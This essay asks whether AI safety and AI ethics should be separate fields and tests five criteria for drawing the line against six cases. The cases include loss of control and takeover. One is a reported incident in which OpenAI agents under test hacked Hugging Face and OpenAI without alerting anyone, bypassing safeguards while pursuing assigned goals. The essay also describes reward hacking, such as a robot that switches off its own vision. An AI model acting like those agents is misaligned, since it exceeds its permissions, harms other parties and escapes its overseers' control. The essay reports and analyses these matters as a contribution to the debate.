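# AI safety and AI ethics: whether takeover and discrimination belong in different categories

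## The two labels, where they came from and what depends on them

AI safety and AI ethics are fields that study the harms of artificial intelligence (AI) and try to prevent them. In common usage, safety is about powerful systems that people may lose control of, and ethics is about bias, surveillance and the abuse of power through systems already in use. Researchers disagree about where to draw the line between the fields, and some think there should be no line.

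Two cases show how people usually sort harms between the fields. In the summer of 2026, swarms of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) worked together to hack the software platform Hugging Face and OpenAI itself. They alerted no human, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, an NPR guide from September 2026. Almost anyone would call this a safety story. In a more ordinary case, police run an image from a shop camera through face-matching software, which returns a man who only looks like the thief, and officers arrest him. American police have made wrongful arrests this way, and the people who study such arrests mostly work under the name of AI ethics.

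The cases are more alike than the labels suggest. In both, software did something its operators did not want and harmed someone else.

### What the terms mean

*Loss of control* means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. The extreme case is takeover, in which AI systems rather than people decide humanity's future. The Hugging Face hack is a small instance at most, since OpenAI was later able to disclose what its agents had done.

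*Algorithmic discrimination* means that an automated system treats people worse, or makes mistakes about them more often, because of race, sex or another protected trait, or in a pattern that follows such a trait, whether or not anyone intends it. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine a rejected mortgage applicant who sues a bank over a racially biased algorithm. The bank replies that this is impossible because the algorithm never sees an applicant's race, but the algorithm can still discriminate by race if it sees something correlated with race, such as a home address. A single false face match is an error, but it becomes evidence of discrimination when such errors affect one group more often than another.

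*AI safety* has a wide sense and a narrow one. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the wide sense, in which the field seeks to prevent or reduce the harms that AI systems cause. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, describes the narrow sense, in which the field is mainly about what happens once AI can compete with humanity for control. Some writers also use *safety* to mean a property of a system rather than a field. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines it as a system's avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to individuals, environments or institutions. The false arrest is a safety failure under this definition and the wide sense, but not under the narrow sense.

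*AI ethics* also has a narrow and a wide sense. Häggström's list for the field covers bias, deepfakes, intellectual property, privacy and the energy that AI systems consume, all of them problems of present-day technology. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* includes the question of how we can control these systems. In its wide sense, each term covers much of the other field, and a good part of the dispute arises because one side uses a wide sense and the other a narrow one.

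*Alignment* is the work of making AI systems behave in line with human values and safety rules. The worry behind it, as Vox explained in August 2022, is that the usual methods of training and oversight may stop working as systems grow more powerful, and that people may hand the future to systems whose goals they do not understand. Safety and ethics researchers use the word for different problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes safety researchers as asking how to hold a system to an objective, and ethics researchers as asking whose values the objective represents.

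Moral philosophy also distinguishes harms from wrongs. A *harm* makes someone worse off, while a *wrong* denies someone something they have a right to, whether or not they end up worse off. The man in the false-match case suffers both. If a bank turns down an applicant on accurate and relevant grounds, she is worse off, but arguably nobody has wronged her. If police scan every face at a lawful demonstration and then delete the images, the marchers may be no worse off in any way they could point to, yet many people would say that the police wronged them. The wide definition of safety is based on harm, so it covers the scanned march only if violating a right counts as a harm in itself.

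### Where the two communities came from

The people who started the safety community first called their subject ethics. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote about superintelligence (machines whose general intellectual abilities far exceed those of humans) in a 2003 paper titled *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, though he insisted that its problems were "quite distinct" from those of the automation of the day. His later handbook chapter with Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with the mortgage lawsuit, closes with superintelligence, and treats both as ethics. In 2016 Yudkowsky still presented his worries at a New York University conference called the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. *The Ethical Questions Behind Artificial Intelligence* (Conn, 2016) reports that he likened AI run amok to the overeager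 broom that Mickey Mouse brings to life.

This group was set apart by its concern with existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or something comparably final. In Roytburg and Miller's summary, Bostrom holds that the possible outcomes of superintelligence are so extremely good or bad that alignment research has to come before superintelligence is built, and Yudkowsky holds that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and kill everyone. The group's usual example is an AI instructed to make as many paperclips as possible, which converts everything within reach into paperclips because its instructions don't rule that out.

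*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned these concerns into a technical programme built around five problems: limiting the damage a system does while pursuing its goal, stopping it from scoring well on a measure without doing the task ("reward hacking"), supervising it on work that people cannot easily check, letting it explore safely while it learns, and keeping it reliable in conditions unlike its training. None of these problems requires a superintelligence. For example, a face matcher that learned mostly from pictures of white men and fails on other faces has the fifth problem.

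Roytburg and Miller trace the ethics community to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. In 2018 it gained two annual conferences, one on fairness, accountability and transparency (now FAccT) and one on AI, ethics and society (AIES). Its best-known figure is probably the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. She co-led Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

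The two groups also explain failures differently. Safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers tend to look at the institutions around the software and the old inequalities that its data carry forward. In the case of the false arrest, a safety researcher might examine the matcher's error rate, and an ethics researcher might ask why officers treated a match as grounds for an arrest. Both questions are useful, but the two groups seldom pursue them together, and Roytburg and Miller found this separation in co-authorship records as well.

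Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, was five months into a year's leave at OpenAI when he gave *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022. He said that AI safety, AI ethics and AI alignment all sound like rough synonyms to an outsider, but that he had had to learn that ethics and alignment were "two communities that despise each other". He compared them to the rival liberation fronts in a Monty Python film. He added that ethics people were almost all on the political left, while alignment people were often centrists or libertarians. This was a newcomer's account, and Aaronson said he was oversimplifying radically.

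Still, the *Vox* article had reported much the same hostility three months earlier. In it, ethics researchers accused alignment researchers of ignoring real problems in favour of ones that might never arise. Many alignment researchers regarded much of the ethics work at the big laboratories as public relations.

Aaronson named ethics and alignment as the hostile parties. He used "safety" for the whole range, saying he wanted a field that could cover every worry about AI, from the most immediate to the most speculative. Retellings tend to lose this distinction. Häggström, for example, recounts the parties as ethics and safety. The slip is understandable because many people use "safety" and "alignment" interchangeably, but it turns a lecture that used the wide sense of "safety" into evidence for the narrow one.

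### What depends on the label

The labels matter because people outside the two communities act on them. Otherwise, each community could simply keep its own.

The definition of AI safety can affect whom a government asks for advice. A committee on AI safety in the narrow sense will want people who can test whether a model deceives its overseers, but it has no obvious reason to invite a civil-rights lawyer or a man whom police arrested by mistake. In March 2024 the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the White House, held a panel on what “AI safety” should cover. Albergotti (2024) reported on the panel for the news site Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* and argued for a narrow use, partly on grounds of expertise. He wrote that the people who guard against accidental nuclear war should probably not also be the ones who check whether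 image generators reflect ethnic diversity.

A project's funding prospects can also depend on which of the two labels it carries. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, came to see advanced AI as one of the largest risks to humanity, and donors close to it funded research centres and laboratories working on safety and alignment. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* (2023) reports that one of these donors, the foundation Open Philanthropy, gave MIRI about $14.8 million in five grants between 2016 and 2020. Around the time of that article, Microsoft, Twitch and Twitter were laying off their AI ethics teams. This doesn't show that safety grew at the expense of ethics, because the philanthropists and the technology companies were spending different money.

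The labels also affect the scope of laws and public bodies. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House work on a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Albergotti that the UK's AI Safety Institute, announced in autumn 2023, had narrowed safety to technical issues with future advanced systems. In a speech the same weekend, the US vice president had counted young people's mental health, fraud against the elderly and the algorithmic surveillance of workers as AI safety issues. If Nelson's description is right, such surveillance fell outside the British institute's definition of safety.

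Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion, telling Albergotti that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to make fair loans are different projects and need different names. His own chapter with Bostrom opens with the example of an unfair loan. He thought most people in the field of AI bias were scornful of extinction risk, and he guessed that the field was widening the meaning of "safety" to put an end to work on preventing extinction. Albergotti worried that if "safety" comes to include disputes over diversity, it may attract the same political hostility as those disputes, which would hurt work against bioweapons.

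Albergotti offered an analogy with the American agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm but does not police discrimination or retrain people who lose their jobs. The analogy is fair but limited, because the United States has a separate agency for discrimination at work, with its own powers. A narrow remit for one body does little harm when another body covers the rest. Whether another body does so for AI depends on which institutions exist, not on how the terms are defined.

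Both sides also appeal to the history of the word "safety", though knowing which meaning came first would not settle what a law passed now should cover. Nelson said that the word had always had a broad meaning, established by academic researchers and company trust-and-safety teams. Albergotti wrote that for most of the previous decade a small group had used it for catastrophic risks. According to *ITPro Today*, it used to refer to practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Probably all three describe how some people used the word.

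### More than two camps

By 2026 the picture of two rival communities had become too simple. The NPR guide describes safetyists, who fear catastrophe or extinction, and an AI ethics camp, which wants attention on harms AI already causes. It also describes effective accelerationists and the "tech right", who want AI to advance with little or no regulation, and a populist right that worries about jobs, child safety, the industry's political power and threats to religious values. Another faction regards AI as a powerful but normal technology. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out that view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject treating it like a separate species.

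The guide's own boundaries are not very firm. It separates effective altruists from safetyists because the first group generally provides funding while the second does research and campaigns, but it lists Yudkowsky, who does research and campaigns, as an effective altruist.

People in the dispute can also be grouped without the two labels, and a different grouping changes who look like allies. *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, a *New York Times* article republished in India by Business Standard, sorts people by whether they want to slow AI down or speed it up, and includes those who are in the middle or have changed their position. Gebru, who has argued before the European Parliament for a slower AI industry, would presumably be grouped near Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who called for a global slowdown in September 2026. The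 safety and ethics labels put them in opposite camps.

### Three senses of "arbitrary"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to "arbitrary distinctions" between efforts to prevent harm from AI. Calling a distinction arbitrary can express three different complaints, and a reply to one may not answer the others.

The complaint may be that the line between safety and ethics follows *no principle*. If the false arrest belongs to ethics only because the people who study such arrests publish at FAccT, that explains how the sorting came about but doesn't justify it.

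Or people may draw the line using a principle they apply inconsistently. They often propose that ethics deals with present harms and safety with future ones, but the Hugging Face hack has already happened, and nobody moved it to ethics. Häggström, who says he sympathizes mostly with safety, wants to stop describing issues as near-term or long-term because many experts now expect the decisive advances within years.

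Finally, the line between the two labels may follow a real difference that does not justify the decisions people base on it. Blood type, for example, is a good reason to choose one blood donor over another, but an absurd reason to choose one job applicant over another. Extinction would be irreversible and would affect everyone, which is not true of a wrongful arrest. That difference is a good reason to use two words. It may also be a reason to spend more on preventing extinction, though this takes a further argument about probabilities and about what money can achieve. It is much harder to see how it could justify leaving the arrested man without a remedy, or without a say in the rules for the software that picked him out.

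Someone who defends the distinction can answer the objection that it has no principle by stating one, and the objection that it is inconsistent by showing that the principle sorts actual cases the way people do. Neither answer addresses the objection about justification, which has to be answered separately for each thing that depends on the label. The defence might succeed for research budgets and fail for legal protection.

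## Five tests for telling safety from ethics, applied to six cases

Writers on AI have sorted harms into safety and ethics by their severity, timing, cause and kind, and by the sort of research that deals with them. They rarely present any of these as a test. More often, the reader has to work out the test from a one-line definition of the field or a company's published policy.

A good test would sort real cases roughly the way people already sort them, without mentioning who studies them. Six cases are enough to show how each test does. Three are already familiar: a takeover, the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents under test, and the wrongful arrest after a false face match. The other three are new:

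- **An engineered pathogen.** Someone who wants to start an epidemic asks a language model for help, and the model gives it.
- **A hiring model.** An employer's software ranks women below equally qualified men.
- **The gun detector.** In October 2025 police in Baltimore County, Maryland, confronted a student after an AI gun detector misread a snack bag.

Most people would put the takeover, the break-in and the pathogen under safety, and the arrest and the hiring model under ethics. The gun detector doesn't clearly belong under either, which makes it the most useful of the six cases.

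### Severity

Under the severity test, a harm belongs to safety if it could be catastrophic and to ethics otherwise. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call a closely related view the Catastrophic Conception and found it in the field's descriptions of itself. In 2024, for example, Dalrymple and colleagues described "the AI safety problem" as the claim that sufficiently advanced AI may permanently disempower humanity or threaten its survival.

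The companies that build the most capable models have had to decide how much harm counts as severe. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European law, covers risks of "severe harm". These include the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, in a single incident. Its four categories are cyberattacks, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its own policy for the gravest risks, sets a much higher threshold for severe harm, which is death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people would count as severe only under the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

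Other developers have similar policies. Anthropic (2026) describes its own as a voluntary framework for mitigating catastrophic risks. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) targets "severe risks", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* divides into two groups. The first is misuse (weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation), and the second is automated AI research and misalignment. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the twelve developers with published policies share the idea of a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose severe risk unless the developer took new precautions.

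The takeover and the pathogen pass this test easily. The arrest and the hiring model fail it. The gun detector also fails, because an armed confrontation at a school could kill someone but is very unlikely to kill fifty people.

The Hugging Face break-in is harder to judge. No deaths have been reported, so it is minor by the damage done. But OpenAI's definition is about risk, and its loss-of-control category includes a model evading its developer's controls. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and began rewriting its main safety policy, though the company said the break-in was not the only reason. The break-in counts as severe because of what it suggests more capable agents might do. Judging it this way is sensible, but the verdict then depends on a forecast.

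Whether the hiring model's failure counts as a safety problem depends on the wording of the threshold. Suppose the software costs a million women $1,000 each in lost pay. The total is a billion dollars, but no single incident comes close to that. The failure might meet a threshold for total losses but would never meet one for losses per incident.

Severity is only one of the five conditions a risk must meet before OpenAI tracks it closely under the *Preparedness Framework*. There must also be a plausible route to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure the relevant capability. The harm must be "net new", meaning that people could not have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Discrimination in hiring fails the "net new" condition however severe it is, because employers already discriminated without AI.

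Both companies use severity to pick out the part of safety work that needs special procedures, and neither claims that severity defines safety. In a footnote to the same framework, OpenAI explains that its safety work also covers many lesser harms, and that it set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size. Google presents its framework as a complement to its other responsibility and safety practices. Which risks fall into that part can change. In April 2025 OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced that the company would handle the risk of AI persuasion outside that framework, partly by restricting the use of its products in political campaigns. The *Frontier Governance Framework* now lists harmful manipulation, including election interference, alongside biological weapons, though OpenAI calls its approach to the category exploratory.

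### Time

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) nearly states the time test when it says that AI safety focuses on the long-term risks of creating artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. People who favor a focus on short-term issues have drawn the same distinction. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, described watching four White House symposia on AI at which researchers repeatedly insisted that the talks stick to short-term issues.

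Under this test, a harm belongs to safety if no existing system could cause it, and to ethics if one could. The test has to be about future systems rather than future harms, because all prevention is about future harm. An auditor who checks a hiring model for bias before it goes on sale, for example, is trying to stop something that has not happened yet, but nobody would call that a long-term concern.

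The takeover then falls under safety, and the arrest, the hiring model and the gun detector fall under ethics, as one would expect. But the Hugging Face break-in also falls under ethics, because existing agents carried it out, though hardly anyone would classify it that way.

A defender of the test can reply that the break-in matters mainly as an early sign of what later systems will do. That may be right, but then its importance depends on how bad the later events could be, which is the severity test again. An early sign can also point to harms that people file under ethics. For example, one false match may be the first visible result of a face-matching system that a police force is about to use everywhere.

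The test also has the odd consequence that a risk changes fields when technology advances. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable of posing severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Sixteen months later, according to Free Press Journal, the company had determined that its upcoming system Astra might have reached the critical threshold for cyber capabilities. If it had, a future risk had become a present one, but the people working on it had not moved from safety to ethics. The pathogen case would change fields in the same way once a model became good enough to help.

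*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which gave AI safety much of its technical agenda, did not use the time test. Amodei, Olah and colleagues thought that extreme scenarios about superintelligence could lead to needlessly speculative discussion, and they chose problems whose solutions would help with both short-term and long-term risks. Their section on related efforts mentions people who worry about superintelligence, under the heading "Futurist Community", as well as work on discrimination, so the paper treated both topics as adjacent to its subject. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* borrows its list of problems from this paper and says that avoiding some of them is a realistic goal with current technology, which fits badly with its own definition of the field.

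### Cause

Under the cause test, a harm belongs to safety if it comes from machine behaviour that nobody intended, and not if it comes from what people deliberately do with a machine. Amodei and colleagues drew this line in their work on *accidents*, which happen when a designer has an objective or task in mind, perhaps only informally, and the system built for it produces harmful results the designer did not expect. They noted that public discussions often call reducing accident risk "AI safety".

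"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" grouped its five problems by what went wrong in the design and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the robot earns rewards only for moving a box across a room, it will probably knock over a vase in its way. If it earns rewards for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision. It should throw away a stray sweet wrapper and keep a stray phone, but it cannot ask about every object. If it has never met a pet, it may try to wash one with soap.

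An accident in this sense does not require a malfunction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can do its task very well and still produce consequences its designers wanted to avoid. The paper writes $\Pi$ for the set of policies (ways of behaving) open to a system, and $\Pi_H$ for the smaller set that meets the stated human and safety criteria. The specification has failed if the policy that does best on the criterion the designer gave the system to optimize lies outside $\Pi_H$.

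Both the AI that turns everything within reach into paperclips and the hiring model fit this description. If the hiring criterion is agreement with the employer's past decisions, and those decisions favoured men, the policy that scores best ranks women lower. That policy lies outside $\Pi_H$ for any employer who wanted a fair ranking. The two cases differ enormously in scale, but their causes have the same form, so a test based on cause cannot put one in safety and the other in ethics.

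Amodei and colleagues partly acknowledged this. They treated fairness as separate from accidents, but listed it with privacy and misuse under "Related Problems in Safety" and wrote that many of these topics are closely related to accidents or overlap with them.

The arrest and gun detector cases are also accidents, at least in part. Amodei and colleagues wanted a system facing unfamiliar inputs to perform well most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or ask a person. They warned that trained systems often give wrong answers with high confidence, and that safety checks which depend on such systems may fail silently. The Baltimore County gun detector is a safety check of this kind, although its failure was obvious.

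But in both cases the software only produced an alert or a match, and it was people who handcuffed the man and confronted the student. Amodei and colleagues thought that systems that only give people recommendations typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm, compared with systems that control things directly. These two cases count against that view, because police officers can take the direct action that the software cannot. The 2016 scheme sorts failures by the stage of technical design at which they arose, so it leaves out the officers' part. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the problems with real uses of AI and looked for aspects of each case that current frameworks do not adequately address. An officer's readiness to believe a machine seems to be one such aspect.

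The pathogen case is difficult for a different reason. The model did what the user asked, so this was no accident, and the cause test excludes it from safety even though OpenAI's and Google's frameworks both include weapons. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* would class it under security, because it assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security. It explains why the two need different tools with the example of sending a message. If noise might corrupt the message, the sender can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and the receiver can recompute it to detect changes. But an eavesdropper can change the text and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender and receiver need a secret key.

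That is a good reason to separate accidents from attacks, but it does not separate safety from ethics. The same paper counts inherent biases and ethical oversights among the sources of safety failures. By its definitions, a biased medical system would be unsafe even if no hacker could get into it, and the hiring model is a safety case too.

The Hugging Face break-in is one as well, because OpenAI wanted to test its agents and did not want them to break into another company. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the case highlighted how advanced models can bypass safeguards "while pursuing assigned goals". It was also a security failure for Hugging Face.

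### Kind of harm

Under another test, safety is about injury to people and damage to things, while ethics is about violations of rights. Albergotti's comparison with the American workplace-safety agency relies on this distinction, and Yudkowsky's contrast between killing everyone and making unfair loans partly relies on it too.

Engineers have an official version of it. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, sets out two international standards bodies' rules for people who draft safety standards. It defines *harm* as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, and *safety* is freedom from risk that is not tolerable. The earlier definition of harm, in ISO/IEC (1990), referred to "physical injury" and did not mention the environment.

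By this definition, the pathogen belongs to safety. The hiring model does not, because a woman who misses out on a job loses income and perhaps has her rights violated, but suffers no damage to her health or property. The wrongful arrest is not a safety matter either, if the officers do not hurt the man. So far the test matches ordinary usage.

It also gives a clear answer about the gun detector, whose harm is too small to matter under the severity test. Guide 51 defines a *hazardous situation* as one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a potential source of harm. A student facing police who expect him to have a gun is in such a situation, whether or not anyone fires. The detector that put him there was itself a safety product, which schools install to protect students from shootings. Guide 51 addresses this problem in general terms, advising drafters to take care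 that a measure against one risk does not create another intolerable risk.

The manufacturer of such a detector would find little support in Guide 51 for the defence that its software only raises an alert and the police are responsible for what follows. Guide 51 requires drafters to consider *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, meaning use that the supplier did not intend but that predictable human behaviour can bring about. Sending police in response to a gun alert is not even misuse, since that is the alert's purpose. Guide 51 also ranks remedies, with safer design first, protective devices second, and information for users last, because people may not follow it. A line in the manual telling schools to check each image before calling the police would therefore be the weakest kind of remedy.

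If AI systems took over but ran the world competently, kept everyone healthy and left all property intact, people would still lose any say in their own future. Most would think this a terrible wrong, but it would involve no harm as Guide 51 defines the term. The test would therefore assign this kind of takeover to ethics, which is far from ordinary usage. The Hugging Face break-in is doubtful for a similar reason, because it is unclear whether intruders who destroy nothing have damaged property.

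One could fix the definition by counting loss of liberty as a harm. Safety would then include the bloodless takeover, but also the wrongful arrest, because the arrested man loses his liberty too. I see no principled way to include one and exclude the other except by counting how many people lose their liberty, which repeats the severity test.

### Method

The method test sorts work by how the research is done instead of by the harm it addresses. Work belongs to safety if it uses engineering methods, and to ethics if it is moral or social inquiry. Harding and Kirk-Giannini call the safety half of this idea the Engineering Conception. As they describe it, engineers identify the hazards that a system presents, estimate how likely each one is, and recommend ways to reduce the overall risk.

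This test sorts studies rather than events, and researchers can study any of the six cases either way. Its results are close to the reverse of how people use the words "safety" and "ethics". Under this test, an engineer who measures how often face-matching software confuses people from different groups is doing safety work, while Bostrom's argument that a superintelligence might pursue goals that conflict with ours belongs to ethics because it is philosophy.

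It is also unclear which engineering methods the test could rely on. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), established software safety methods assume that people explicitly programmed the structure that controls a system. AI systems that learn their behaviour from data don't meet that assumption, so those methods are not enough by themselves. For example, Amodei and colleagues wrote that engineers have used formal verification to prove mathematically that the entire American federal system for preventing aircraft collisions meets its specification, but that such proofs are often not feasible for modern machine learning.

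Even where the methods work, they depend on a moral judgement. Guide 51 defines safety in terms of tolerable risk, which it defines as the level of risk that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". An engineer can measure how often a gun detector raises a false alarm and how often police draw their weapons in response. She cannot measure how many such confrontations a school should accept in return for a better chance of stopping a shooting, or whether it matters if they mostly happen to the same group of students. Until someone answers those questions, she cannot say whether the detector is safe under Guide 51's definition.

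### Where the tests disagree

The table gives the field to which each test assigns each case, next to the label that most people would use.

| Case | Usual label | Severity | Time | Cause | Kind of harm | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety | Safety if people are hurt, otherwise ethics | Either |
| Hugging Face break-in | Safety | Safety, judged by the risk | Ethics | Safety | Doubtful | Either |
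| Engineered pathogen | Safety | Safety | Depends on current models | Neither (security) | Safety | Either |
| Wrongful arrest | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics | Safety, in part | Ethics | Either |
| Hiring model | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics | Safety, unless intended | Ethics | Either |
| Gun detector | Unsettled | Ethics | Ethics | Safety, in part | Safety | Either |

No two of the tests agree on all six cases. The severity test matches ordinary usage best, giving the usual label in all five cases that have one. The kind-of-harm test is next, differing from ordinary usage only on the bloodless takeover and perhaps the break-in. The cause test does worse than its prominence in the technical literature would suggest, because it counts the hiring model as a safety problem but not the pathogen.

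Combining tests does not obviously help. People often join severity to time by saying that safety is about catastrophes from future systems, but this excludes the Hugging Face break-in, which severity alone would include. Safety could instead be a cluster, as many ordinary words are, so that a case belongs if it passes enough of the tests and no single test is essential. But the break-in passes the cause test outright and the severity test with a qualification, while the gun detector passes the kind-of-harm test outright and the cause test with a qualification. On a rough count, they are about equally good examples of safety, so it is hard to include the break-in in the cluster without also including the detector.

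So a defender of the usual labels should probably choose the severity test, despite its drawbacks. The label would depend on predictions, so people who disagree about what AI agents will be able to do in five years will also disagree about whether the break-in was a safety matter or an expensive nuisance. The line also has to fall somewhere on a continuous scale, and OpenAI alone has drawn it in two different places.

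The biggest problem with the severity test is that it matches the way people sort AI research only by giving "safety" a meaning the word has almost nowhere else. Outside AI, an accident doesn't have to kill fifty people to be a safety problem. A ladder that collapses under one person is unsafe. If only catastrophes count, then a self-driving car that runs over a pedestrian has no safety problem, and neither does a gun detector that brings armed police to a student with a bag of snacks.

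This could mislead people who see the word in the name of a committee or a policy. ISO/IEC note that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, and they recommend replacing the word, wherever possible, with a description of what the thing is for, such as "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Under that advice, a policy that covers only catastrophes would have "catastrophe" in its title, so a parent in Baltimore County would not expect it to cover the gun detector at her son's school.

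## The argument that the boundary is arbitrary

The standard for all five tests is how people already sort cases. Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead ask what a concept of AI safety ought to do for the people who use it, and then which definition would do that best. Philosophers call this method *conceptual engineering*.

People who consider the boundary arbitrary think usage is a poor guide because researchers' habits don't match their definitions. Many safety researchers would probably accept the wide definition of their field if asked, yet they often treat work on bias or privacy as marginal. Wikipedia's entry similarly defines AI safety as a field for preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences of AI, but then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risk.

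The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A good concept of AI safety should explain what makes the field's central projects parts of one field, and it should help to reduce the harms that AI causes.
2. The *Safety Conception* counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. It explains the field's unity better than its rivals do.
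3. A research community that adopted it would also prevent more harm.
4. So researchers and policymakers ought to adopt it.
5. Work on bias, privacy and surveillance aims to reduce harms from AI, so it is AI safety research. The people who do it should share venues, teams, funders and a place in policy discussions with the people who work on catastrophe.

The rivals are the Catastrophic Conception, which looks only or mainly to catastrophes from future systems, and the Engineering Conception, which goes by method.

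### What unites the research

The Safety Conception explains why people who do very different work can belong to the same field. One philosopher asks whether any intelligent agent would have reasons to seek power, and a programmer builds software that flags unusual inputs, but both are trying to prevent harm from AI.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the rivals explain this less well. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers test whether a model withstands hostile inputs, train it on people's ratings of its answers, or study its internal computations, and none of these projects is deeply connected to catastrophe. The problem with the Engineering Conception is that it excludes the philosopher.

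The best evidence for this argument is that a language model's hate speech and its bomb-making instructions have the same cause. The model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, which contains both racist abuse and chemistry. Many of the remedies are the same too. Developers can remove the worst documents from the training text, train the model further to refuse, or screen its inputs and outputs. Some catastrophic risks are also larger versions of harms that ethics researchers already study. For example, if AI permanently deprived people of political power by undermining democratic institutions, the early stages might look a lot like today's manipulation and misinformation.

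The hate-speech example is a good one, but it doesn't show that the two harms deserve equal priority. A loose wire can make a lamp flicker or burn down a house. Electricians don't need separate training for the two problems, but the fire is more urgent. Researchers have a reason to talk to each other when two harms share a cause, but funders still need another basis for dividing money between them.

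The remedies differ even more than the causes. A filter that catches 999 out of every 1,000 harmful answers is excellent for hate speech, where the damage depends mostly on how much abuse people see. The same catch rate may be useless for bomb instructions, because someone who wants them can keep asking and needs to succeed only once. The two filters also require different experts. A chemist can check whether a recipe works, but judging whether a sentence is hateful often requires knowing who is speaking and to whom.

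The fact that harms lie on a continuum does not make a line between them arbitrary either. Dusk becomes night gradually, but a rule that drivers must use headlights at night is still sensible. Someone who wants to keep "safety" for catastrophes can agree that they shade into lesser harms and still insist that the far end of the scale is different. A country can rerun a manipulated election, but not if it has permanently lost the power to hold one. The continuity argument therefore counts against the view that safety and ethics are unrelated subjects, but it does not rule out using severity to distinguish them.

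The two literatures have drifted some way apart. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) compares papers from both and finds methods exclusive to safety, including most work that traces the circuits inside a model, and concerns mostly exclusive to ethics, such as software that manages workers. Defenders of the boundary could take this as evidence that safety and ethics are two subjects, while critics could see it as damage the boundary has caused.

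### Three imagined research communities

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three imaginary research communities to show that their definition would prevent more harm. In the *Safe Scenario*, the community ranks projects by how much harm from AI it expects each to prevent, and governments consult whoever knows most about preventing such harm. The *Catastrophic Scenario* is the same except that only catastrophic harms from future systems count. In the *Engineering Scenario*, every harm counts, but the community ranks only engineering projects and governments consult only engineers. They argue that the Safe Scenario should prevent the most harm because the other two rule out some projects and experts before anyone has looked at their merits.

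As a piece of logic this is hard to fault. Let $P$ be all the projects that a funder could support, let $C$ be the smaller set aimed at catastrophe, and let $h(S)$ be the harm that a set of projects $S$ would prevent. For any fixed budget, counting only the sets that the funder can afford,

$$\max_{S \subseteq P} h(S) \;\ge\; \max_{S \subseteq C} h(S)$$

because everything in $C$ is also in $P$. A funder with more options can always do at least as well.

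But this assumes the funder knows $h$, and real funders don't. They rely on track records, fashion, and what they can measure before the grant runs out. A funder with poor judgement may do better with fewer options, just as someone who overspends may do better with part of their salary locked in a pension.

Whether restricting the field to catastrophe would help therefore depends on which mistakes funders tend to make. Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that technical work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. They count this in favour of the wide definition, but it also suggests that funders who can choose anything will favour such work and neglect dangers from systems that nobody has built. Funders could also give too much weight to catastrophe. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) cites research suggesting that people's assessments of long-term catastrophic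 risk can be biased and poorly founded, in which case the restriction would lock in a mistake. We can't use the Safe Scenario to determine which error is more common, because it stipulates a community that ranks projects by merit.

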